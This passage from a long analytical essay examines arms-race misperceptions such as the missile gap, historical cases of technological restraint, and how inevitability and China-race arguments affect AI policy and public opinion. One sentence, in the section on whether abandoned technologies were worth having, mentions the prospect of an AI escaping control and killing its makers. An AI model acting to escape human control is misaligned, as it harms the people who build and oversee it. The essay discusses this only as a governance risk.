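An article in The New York Review of Books rejected Wohlstetter's conclusion, arguing that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the estimated worst case and that pessimistic officials treated the worst case as the likely one. Wohlstetter has the better evidence on the number of launchers in the 1960s. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* also finds that American estimates were generally too low in that decade. It finds that they were too low by about as many ICBM launchers as they had been too high in the 1950s, though this was a much smaller share of the Soviet force.

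But the 51 predictions he used are weaker evidence than they seem. Two defence secretaries made them all, often repeating the same assumption from one year to the next, so one mistaken idea about Soviet aims could account for most of the errors. His test also begins just after the missile gap ended. Starting in 1955 would have added the largest overestimates of the period to his sample. He thought officials sometimes guess too high, sometimes too low, and "sometimes even get it right", and he did not claim that underestimating was the rule.

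### Why false alarms last

Soviet secrecy made the gaps possible. Foreigners could visit only small parts of the country, so they gave great weight to parades and boasts. Soviet leaders took advantage of this, since a weak rival can have good reason to look as if it is racing. Khrushchev claimed to have far more missiles than he did because he wanted the United States to respect a force he had not yet built.

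Secrecy on the American side made mistakes harder to correct. Few people could see the U-2 photographs, and the September 1961 estimate was top secret. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

Planners also have reason to prepare for the worst, because underestimating a rival may lose the country a war, while overestimating it wastes money. It is often sensible to insure against an unlikely danger, but it is misleading to cite the worst-case estimate in a speech as the number of missiles the enemy has.

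Some institutions benefit from alarm. In the 1960 forecasts, the Air Force, which operated American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest figures for Soviet ICBMs, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The forecasters may all have been honest, since people are easily convinced by evidence that supports what their organisation already wants. Such interests do not always determine the official predictions, which were too low in the 1960s even though the Air Force was asking for money then too.

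### How a false belief starts a real race

A government that acts on a false belief about its rival can set off a security dilemma, in which each state arms in response to the other. Later observers see two states racing and cannot easily tell that one of them was mistaken at the start.

Fear of a German bomb led to a race of this kind, but with the Soviet Union. The American project, begun because of Germany, gave the Soviet Union both a reason to build a bomb and, through spies, much of the information it needed. The Soviet bomb then became the main reason for the American hydrogen bomb. The mistaken belief that the Americans were cheating also helped to drive the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) shares Arbel and Tokson's fear that talk of an AI race with China could help to create one.

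It is less clear that the missile gap caused the Soviet build-up of the 1960s. According to the CIA history, Soviet leaders made sacrifices to match or exceed American missile deployments, which suggests that they were reacting to the American build-up. But if the September 1961 estimate was right, the Soviets had begun work on their second ICBM in about 1958, before the United States had deployed many of its own, and already wanted several hundred. The American build-up may have made the Soviet one larger or faster, but the Soviets would probably have built a substantial force anyway.

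A simple model shows how worst-case planning could keep such a race going. Suppose two states start with 100 missiles each and take turns building up to one and a half times the other's total. After four turns, one of them has about 506. Wohlstetter objected that governments do not behave like this, because they have other uses for the money. He cited a hypothetical race from a 1958 study, in which the Soviets built 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers and the West responded with half a million. Those missiles would have cost more than America's national product.

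In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, Wohlstetter (1974) added that a large threat may discourage a response. McNamara decided against a full missile defence for American cities partly because he expected the Soviets could overwhelm it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) extended Wohlstetter's case against the idea that American weapons programmes drive the Soviets or other rivals to arm. These objections show that rivals do not react automatically, though a smaller reaction can still leave both sides worse off.

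### What a few famous cases can show

The German bomb and the missile gap show that intelligent people with access to secret information can be badly wrong about a race. Belfield chose these cases as warnings, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. Historians also have less to write about when a government correctly notices a rival's programme and responds sensibly. Western intelligence both underestimated and overestimated Iraq, and the lesson people draw could depend on which error they remember. Inspectors who arrived in 1991 found a much larger nuclear programme than most analysts had expected, but after the invasion of 2003 inspectors found no active programme.

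We can't estimate how far to trust an alarm without knowing how often people raise one when a rival is racing and how often they raise one when it isn't. Suppose that in 100 rivalries, 50 rivals are racing, and experts raise the alarm in 45 of those cases. If they also raise it in 30 of the other 50, 60 per cent of alarms are right. If they raise it in only 10, 82 per cent are right. Famous false alarms show that experts sometimes raise the alarm when a rival isn't racing, but not whether they do so in closer to 10 or 30 of those 50 cases.

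Even with a complete list of past alarms about rivals, it would be hard to judge which were right. An alarm will look false if the rival gave up because our programme convinced it that it could not win, and true if the rival started only because we did. It can also be unclear what counts as "racing". In 1960 the Soviet Union was developing a better ICBM as fast as it could but deploying hardly any of its existing model.

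Belfield's advice to check first makes sense whenever checking costs much less than a sprint and gives an answer before the sprint has gone too far to stop, even if we don't know how often alarms are false. The U-2 met both conditions fairly well for the bombers. The satellites were also good value, but by the time they settled the question of the missile gap, the dozen American weapons programmes were already under way. Alsos found its proof in Strasbourg eight months before the first atomic test, early enough to reconsider the project, but Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of what the Allies had learned.

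## When restraint has held and when it has failed

The story of the Manhattan Project encourages the belief that people never give up a useful technology. If they never do, the first premise of the inevitability argument holds. One clear exception would refute that belief, so it is more informative to ask how often people have forgone something valuable, for how long, and in what circumstances.

### Three lists and a chart

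Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI, collected examples of delayed or abandoned technologies for a 2022 essay in Verfassungsblog. Some of the delays had nothing to do with caution. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other examples were deliberate decisions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust" weapons, and Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb was never built. Maas has put his full list at about 160 candidates and says many need much more analysis. Some will probably have to be dropped. For example, he includes Japan's supposed ban on guns, and he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to ideas about masculinity, although their batteries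 were also poor.

AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if someone expected to gain substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. By October 2023, the group had investigated three cases and listed eleven more as plausible in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

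One of the three is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The group estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, but safety is hard to show without experiments. Another is nuclear power, which Italy banned and American safety rules made far more expensive. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner.

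In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa says his biggest doubt about these cases is how much of a technology's value its developers could have captured. A technology worth a trillion dollars to the world may have been worth closer to ten billion to anyone able to build it. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell, and a drug company might have earned little more by finishing a vaccine two months earlier.

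Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, gives a longer and looser list of valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics seems to have slowed. It includes genetically modified food, fracking and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also doubts that the economic pressure to develop a technology is as strong as people think, even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

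Kelly, who believes that technologies are inevitable, looked for official bans on them by nations, religious groups or whole cultures over the last thousand years. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he reports finding about 40 and plots how long each lasted against when it began. Recent bans were much shorter than old ones, and he concludes that a ban can only postpone a technology.

But Kelly's chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began ten years before he drew the chart could appear only if it had lasted less than ten years, while one from 1400 could appear after lasting for centuries. Recent bans would therefore look short even if bans were lasting longer than ever. Kelly also leaves out restraint that did not need a law, as with geoengineering.

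None of these counts gives a rate of restraint, because nobody has counted the feasible technologies that people did pursue. Maas thinks we probably underestimate how common restraint is, because far more people remember the weapons that exist than the proposals that were dropped. Five better-documented cases show more clearly why people hold back.

### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. According to *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had just come to fruition after 25 years of work when President Nixon ended it.

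The initiative came partly from inside the government. The State Department's guide to the documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, shows that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review in the spring of 1969. That November, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced all lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and confined research to defence. He cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which might include global epidemics. The United States added toxins to the ban in February 1970 and destroyed its stocks over the next three years.

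Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He backed a British draft treaty that led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Germs also act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. And because they are cheap, developing them further might have helped poorer countries more than it helped the United States. Nixon placed fewer limits on chemical weapons, which armies had used on a large scale. He promised only that the United States would not use them first, and it kept a stockpile for retaliation. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which set out his decisions, told officials to stop using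 the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to the two programmes separately.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

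In late February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, and that a few experiments should still wait. The moratorium had lasted about seven months. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules for the research it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

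Hardly anyone at Asilomar wanted to abandon the technique, which made the pause easier to accept. A biologist who stopped in 1974 expected to start again, under rules that would also apply to competitors. Cheating would have been fairly pointless, because scientists do experiments largely to publish them, and publishing would have exposed the cheat.

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* compares this episode with the AI moratorium proposed in 2023, which Elon Musk supported shortly before he launched his own AI company. Berg, by contrast, had postponed one of his own experiments in 1971 after colleagues raised concerns about it.

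### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many countries then banned the cloning of human babies. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned child but never offered evidence, and nobody else is known to have done it. There was little temptation to try, because Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts and most people who want a child have safer ways to have one.

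Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations will inherit, is more tempting. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, but the public heard about them only after the girls were born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. The case led to tighter rules, and as far as anyone knows, nobody outside his project has copied him.

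Restraint on creating gene-edited babies is now under more pressure. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that 70 countries have laws against the practice, but also that researchers in two new studies edited human embryos with a more precise method that changes a single letter of DNA. Amander Clark, a biologist not involved in the studies, considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier but now thinks it could one day treat disease.

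NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a company that hopes to persuade Congress to let the US drug regulator consider embryo-editing experiments. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that an earlier company of its founder, Cathy Tie, closed in March 2026 after what she called "co-founder conflict".

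Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening their embryos, but screening does not work for everyone. One couple who spoke to NPR went through several rounds of fertility treatment before finding an embryo without a cancer-causing mutation, and then lost the pregnancy. As embryo editing becomes safer, more people in their position will want it, and R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules. So far the bans have mostly stopped people from doing something that nearly everyone considered too dangerous to want, which is much easier than stopping them from using something that works.

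### Kennedy's forecast

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them now. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990.

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If ten countries built a weapon, around 70 per cent of these programmes did not lead to one. This percentage overstates how common restraint was, because a government that only considered a bomb gave up little by not building one. Still, several countries that held back, such as Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, had gone well beyond discussion.

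Their reasons varied, though cost mattered nearly everywhere. Some did not want to lose American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, a government that gave up the bomb could rely on inspectors to check that its neighbours had done so too. Sweden's leaders came to doubt that a small arsenal would make their country safer.

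Kennedy made the forecast in 1963 while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he expected the weapons to spread unless such efforts succeeded. Governments then did much of what he wanted, so the small number of nuclear states today does not prove that he was wrong.

Restraint failed mostly where a country had a dangerous rival. India tested a nuclear device ten years after China's first test, and Pakistan pursued a bomb because of India. Restraint also failed in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under the control of an international agency. The Americans offered to give up their bombs only after the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused.

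*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers usually treat the plan as a cautionary tale. One lesson they draw is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and nearly every state joined. Countries may accept an unequal bargain if they get enough in return, such as protection or a neighbour's restraint. Stalin, by contrast, was already building a bomb and was being asked to trust an agency he expected the Americans to dominate.

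### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could permanently blind a soldier from far away, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against these weapons, and that October governments adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States cancelled one of its laser weapons the same month. The protocol came into force in 1998, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

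*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists blinding lasers, landmines and exploding bullets as arms control successes, and says that arms control is more likely to work when there are clear lines. The ban on blinding lasers draws a fairly clear line because it is narrow. Armies may still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, measure distances, guide bombs or destroy drones. They gave up very little, since they have many other ways to stop a soldier.

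### The five cases compared

| | Strength of the incentive | Could a rival gain? | How visible were breaches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Moderate, since nuclear weapons could deter the same enemies | Yes, and the Soviet Union tried to | Barely visible | American abandonment, Soviet expansion |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Strong for scientists, and soon for companies | Yes, by publishing first | Hidden in the laboratory, obvious on publication | Delay of about seven months, then limited use |
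| Human cloning and heritable editing | Weak for cloning, growing for editing | Not much so far | Hard to see before a birth | No known human cloning; delay for editing, with one known breach |
| Nuclear weapons since 1963 | Strong for states with a dangerous enemy, weaker for protected allies | Yes, a great deal | Tests obvious, large plants often visible, some programmes hidden for years | Limited spread, to nine states |
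| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Weak | A little | Use visible from injuries, stocks hard to see | Abandonment of a narrow type of weapon |

In most of these cases, a rival could have gained something by going ahead, and breaches were often hard to detect. These conditions made restraint less secure but did not prevent it. The strength of the incentive to pursue a technology predicts the result better. People gave the technology up when the incentive was weak, but accepted a delay or a limit on its spread when it was strong. Five well-known cases cannot establish a rule, but a sceptic of restraint would expect this pattern.

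### Were they worth having?

Sceptics reply that people give up only what they can do without. Armies had better weapons than germs and blinding lasers, and hardly anyone wanted a clone. Many technologies on the longer lists failed or cost too much. Engineers never found a practical way to shield the crew of a nuclear-powered aircraft, and a 10-gigaton bomb has no obvious use. Grace herself wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons "just aren't useful". AI, by contrast, already earns money, and companies and armies expect much more from it.

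The objection rules out a large part of the record, but hindsight makes it easy to apply too freely. Maas warns that when a state decides against a technology because of its risks, people later assume the technology would never have worked. Restraint can also make a technology less useful. Suppose each doubling in the number of power plants of some kind cuts the cost of building one by a fifth. After four doublings, the cost falls to 41 per cent of the original. If strict rules stop construction after the first doubling, the cost stays at 80 per cent, and a critic can say the plants were never competitive.

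Regulation may have held back nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to provide 56 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but it provides about 20 per cent. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that regulation made new plants uneconomic in the United States and slowed reactor research around the world. Korzekwa adds that regulators have an incentive to be strict, since people blame them for an accident but seldom for a plant that was never built. Even so, many countries kept building reactors, and others could burn coal or gas, so the restraint meant giving up something valuable but not irreplaceable.

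Nuclear weapons are the strongest of the five cases against the objection. Nine governments spend enormous sums to keep them, so some governments clearly value them, yet dozens of countries rich enough to build them have not. Recombinant DNA also counts against the objection, since it became the basis of a large industry, but it shows only that people will delay something valuable for months and then follow rules. Biological weapons count partly, because the Soviet Union thought them worth a huge secret programme, but the United States had a substitute. Blinding lasers and human cloning do not count against the objection, and heritable editing will be a real test only when it is safe enough for many parents to want it.

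In each case where restraint has at least partly lasted, the people who held back had another way to get most of what they wanted. The United States had its nuclear arsenal, many countries without nuclear weapons had a powerful ally, and the biologists knew they would soon be back at work. This also helps explain why restraint could last when breaches were hard to detect. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without inspecting Soviet laboratories because he thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviets kept their biological weapons.

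In each case, somebody could also penalise a breach. Only a few countries could supply the equipment for making bomb material, a few agencies paid for most DNA research, and the American biological weapons programme had a single owner who could shut it down. What was forbidden was also fairly clear in each case, although defensive germ research can look much like offensive research.

Maas thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned projects needed many years of work to yield benefits, belonged to a single institution or met strong public dislike. Korzekwa notes that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. A later RAND report on nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering also distinguishes between governing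 physical and non-physical things.

Heninger is more hopeful, partly because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. He also doubts that research simply moves abroad when one country restricts it. Russia and China approved covid vaccines sooner than Western countries, but he says theirs were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. This is weak evidence about AI, because it is only one episode and China is closer to the United States in AI than it was in vaccines. He says most of the recorded global pauses have lasted about 50 years, so there is much less evidence about giving up a technology permanently.

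Grace answers the sceptic differently, arguing that an AI that would probably escape control and kill its makers has no value to them, so they would have no temptation to resist. But this is true only if they believe the AI is that dangerous. A company that expects its system to be safe and profitable will be just as tempted to build it, even if it is wrong.

How much restraint is enough also depends on the danger. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so rules that stop most plants from being built prevent most of the harm. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. If so, restricting AI as successfully as nuclear weapons, which nine countries have instead of the 25 Kennedy feared, would not be enough.

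## What the replies do to an audience

A legislator deciding whether to restrict AI has probably heard many times that nobody can stop it, but seldom if ever how governments came to ban blinding lasers. Hearing the replies so often might make people like the technology more, or convince those who still dislike it that opposing it is pointless. The replies might also give officials a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do, in which case the replies would be common without changing what officials do.

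Most of the research on AI is based on speeches and documents, which makes it hard to tell these possibilities apart. Experiments can distinguish them better, but most of the relevant ones are about other subjects, such as elections and university fees.

### What the senators heard

A Senate subcommittee heard about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses over its six "Oversight of AI" hearings. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared. She describes three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies advance American values by building it.

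Leach's plainest example of someone treating AI as inevitable is Dally's remark about the genie. She also cites Altman's testimony that OpenAI could either give the public time to come to grips with the technology or build a very powerful system in secret, "dropping it on the world all at once". He did not mention the option of not building it. Leach concedes that Altman never said AI was inevitable, but she thinks he took it for granted.

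She argues that the same assumption led Senator Blumenthal to dismiss a pause, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Dally did not testify until the next hearing, so Blumenthal cannot have got the idea from him. Industry was not Blumenthal's only source of advice either, since two of the three witnesses at his own hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter asking for a pause. His comparison with a gold rush also suggests that he had his own reason for dismissing one, which was that too many people hoped to get rich.

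Leach exaggerates when she says that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider regulation to slow AI. At the first hearing, Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable systems, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed their own licensing scheme. Licensing can slow development considerably if the agency is willing to refuse licences. Congress never passed the scheme, but Blumenthal had proposed this form of restraint despite his doubts about a pause.

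The study's best evidence that senators picked up ideas from witnesses concerns the benefits of AI. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat. He may have been repeating Altman, but he could also have got the idea from the news.

Leach says the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Her own table lists eight of the 21 as belonging to the industry alone and five more as having some present or past connection with it. Several of those five, such as the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, were critics of the companies.

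She also quotes typical statements without counting them, so the study cannot show how often senators accepted or rejected inevitability. Showing that testimony influenced them would require more evidence, such as a senator who changed position after a hearing, or staff who could say where a phrase came from.

### National security as an argument against rules

The law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines how people use the competitor argument against regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should drop safety rules that might slow its companies, so that it can win the race and then deal with the risks from a position of strength.

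The argument is older than the current dispute. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. By 2025 OpenAI was telling the US government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google was asking for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri finds the same reasoning in speeches by American officials.

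Abiri sees something similar in Beijing. China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in July 2023, but kept strict controls on content. Abiri admits his evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial, because the government deliberates in secret.

Much of his article is about whether the argument is sound. He says the argument assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down, and that getting ahead makes a country safer. He challenges the first assumption by reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

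He also claims that linking AI leadership to national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". One of his own examples casts doubt on this. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The House passed the ban as part of a larger bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

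People also use the Chinese threat to argue for more government involvement. Anthropic's 2025 submission supported American dominance in AI and urged federal agencies to develop the ability to test powerful models quickly. Abiri notes that Democrats in Congress tend to say well-designed guardrails would strengthen American leadership. Counting how often politicians mention China would therefore not show how many oppose regulation.

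It is also hard to say what Congress would have done if nobody had mentioned China. Congress has gone years without passing a general privacy law, so its failure to pass a strong AI law may need no special explanation. Leach cites research by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who studied more than fifteen hearings that one Senate committee held between 2015 and 2020. At every one, information industry executives described privacy as a matter of personal control. The industry also spends heavily on lobbying, so transcripts cannot show whether its arguments or its lobbying persuaded anybody.

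### Three manifestos

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev say that people outside companies also describe the future of AI as if it were settled. They compared one text from each of three camps. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Another, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls for building faster. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised groups. They asked what future each text describes, whom it favours, what part science plays in it, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

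Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that Andreessen, MIRI and DAIR all take deterministic positions. Andreessen treats free markets and new technology as the only way to achieve prosperity. MIRI presents human extinction or disempowerment as virtually certain unless governments act together. DAIR openly rejects inevitability and defends the right to refuse a technology, but Oldenburg and Papyshev still call its position deterministic because it expects AI to entrench inequality unless people resist.

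The label covers both the warning that disaster will follow unless people act and the very different claim that disaster is inevitable, so acting is useless. The warning is a reason to act, and MIRI would have no reason to publish its own if it thought the outcome was fixed. But a reader who believes that only an immediate worldwide halt would help, and who is sure it won't happen, may still be discouraged by such a warning and conclude that nothing can be done.

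Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic assumptions in the AI policies of several governments. They cite an earlier study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable but planned to develop it differently. So even officials who agree that AI is inevitable can disagree about what to do. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers and suggest that researchers interview the people involved.

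### The same replies in climate policy

In climate policy, too, people accept that a danger is real but argue against doing much about it. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) sorts these arguments into four groups: shifting responsibility to others, favouring measures that change little, stressing the costs of action, and giving up. It lists twelve arguments in all, as *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) notes.

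Two of the groups closely match replies to calls for restraint on AI. The arguments for giving up are that it is too late or politically impossible to change course, much like the inevitability argument. One argument that shifts responsibility is that other countries will take advantage of any country that cuts its emissions. Contrary Magazine's *Scientists Dissect The Tactics Of Climate Delayers* gives the example of American politicians who blame India and China.

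The competitor argument is generally weaker for climate change than for AI. If one country burns less coal, the world warms slightly less, unless other countries burn enough extra to make up the difference. Cutting emissions also doesn't give a rival a new weapon. But the country pays most of the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit, so it can fairly complain about countries that do nothing.

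Lamb and colleagues catalogue arguments for delay to help readers recognise and counter them, but they don't measure whether any of the arguments has changed anyone's mind. A listed argument can still be right in a particular case. For example, an oil company may warn about lost jobs as a delaying tactic, while a miner who gives the same warning may be sincerely worried.

Stern adds that people who want action can also delay it, for example by rejecting any step short of complete transformation. Advocates of restraint on AI could make the same mistake if they held out for a world treaty and refused to support a modest licensing law.

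### Do people come to like what they expect?

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested whether people think less of a political outcome they want as it becomes less likely, and better of one they don't want as it becomes more likely.

In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, they gave a short questionnaire to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. It began with a forecast attributed to a group of experts who were said to have predicted the last four elections almost exactly. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a clear victory for Al Gore to a clear victory for George W. Bush. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's election would be.

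Republicans liked Gore more as his chances of winning rose and liked Bush less as his chances fell. Democrats also liked Gore less as his chances fell. They liked Bush more as his chances rose, but this trend was weaker and not quite statistically significant. People who supported neither party showed no such trend, perhaps because they cared less about the result.

In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of changing over the next three years. The change was a rise for some and a cut for others, and was either small or very large. The more likely a large change was, the more desirable the students rated it, even when it was a rise. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to their ratings.

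Kay and colleagues report tests of statistical significance but no standard measure of effect size. Their election results imply that the forecast explained about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings of Bush and 6 per cent in ratings of Gore, after setting aside the variation that other factors explain. Party explained about 40 per cent. The groups were also small, averaging 17 students for each version of the tuition question. So the forecasts seem to have shifted opinions a little, but not enough to make Republicans support Gore.

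In three field studies, one of them preregistered, Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared opinions in the days just before and just after real changes took effect. San Franciscans rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more once it was in force, as did people in Ontario with a smoking ban and Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* quotes her conclusion that polls taken before a new policy overestimate later opposition.

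Laurin's participants already knew what was coming, so her studies do not show the effect of telling people that something is inevitable. They suggest that deploying a technology may do more to win people over than predicting it. But two of her three examples were bans, and people seem to have adjusted to those too. If people adjusted to a pause on AI in the same way, it could become more popular once it began, and polls taken beforehand would make it look harder to sustain than it was.

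People accept some changes more readily than others. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* says that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's ruling in Roe v. Wade, but that attitudes moved less after the court legalised same-sex marriage. Sometimes people do the opposite and value a freedom more because they are about to lose it. Perhaps they accept a restriction that seems certain and resist one they might still prevent. If so, telling people that AI will certainly take over their work might quiet them, while telling them that it probably will might provoke them.

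None of these experiments measured whether people gave up opposing something they still disliked. That kind of resignation, which could keep a legislator from even drafting a bill for a pause, may matter more in debates about restraint.

### Asking the public about AI and China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an AI race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. They told all participants that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to catastrophic war, or an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone. The rest read nothing further.

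Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. They also asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages. On average, people agreed weakly with both. The articles changed their answers very little, except that those who read Musk's warning were less supportive of military investment.

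Every participant first read that a race was beginning, so the survey could not show what effect mentioning a race has. It was also about military spending, not slowing AI, and took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup did not mention that China might get ahead in the meantime, which is the risk that the competitor argument is about.

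In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked voters whether they preferred to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, or to take a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three quarters of Democrats and three quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. But hardly anyone wants terrorists to have dangerous tools, and fewer voters might have chosen the careful approach if the question had described it as letting China go first.

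A better test would be to ask two random halves of a sample the same question about regulation, but tell only one half that China was unlikely to follow the same rules. None of these surveys did this. They show that many Americans choose caution over speed when a pollster offers the choice, but not how far an argument about China would change their minds.

The Common Dreams opinion piece *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* collects several 2026 polls that show considerable public unease about AI. The Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Gallup found that 71 per cent opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, three in four felt that AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm.

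These figures do not suggest that years of talk about a race have made AI popular. But people may oppose a data centre near their home and still want the country to build many elsewhere, and public opinion might be even more hostile if nobody had mentioned China. The argument may also work better on legislators, who hear more about national security and meet more lobbyists.

### Who gains from the claim

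Common Dreams calls the Chinese threat a "performative manipulation" that executives and officials use to justify an unpopular technology. One of its examples is the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who plans to build a 9-gigawatt data centre in Utah despite strong opposition from residents. O'Leary told CNN that anyone who wanted China to lead should "just stop building data centers". Abiri similarly says that the case for deregulation persists because it suits companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories.

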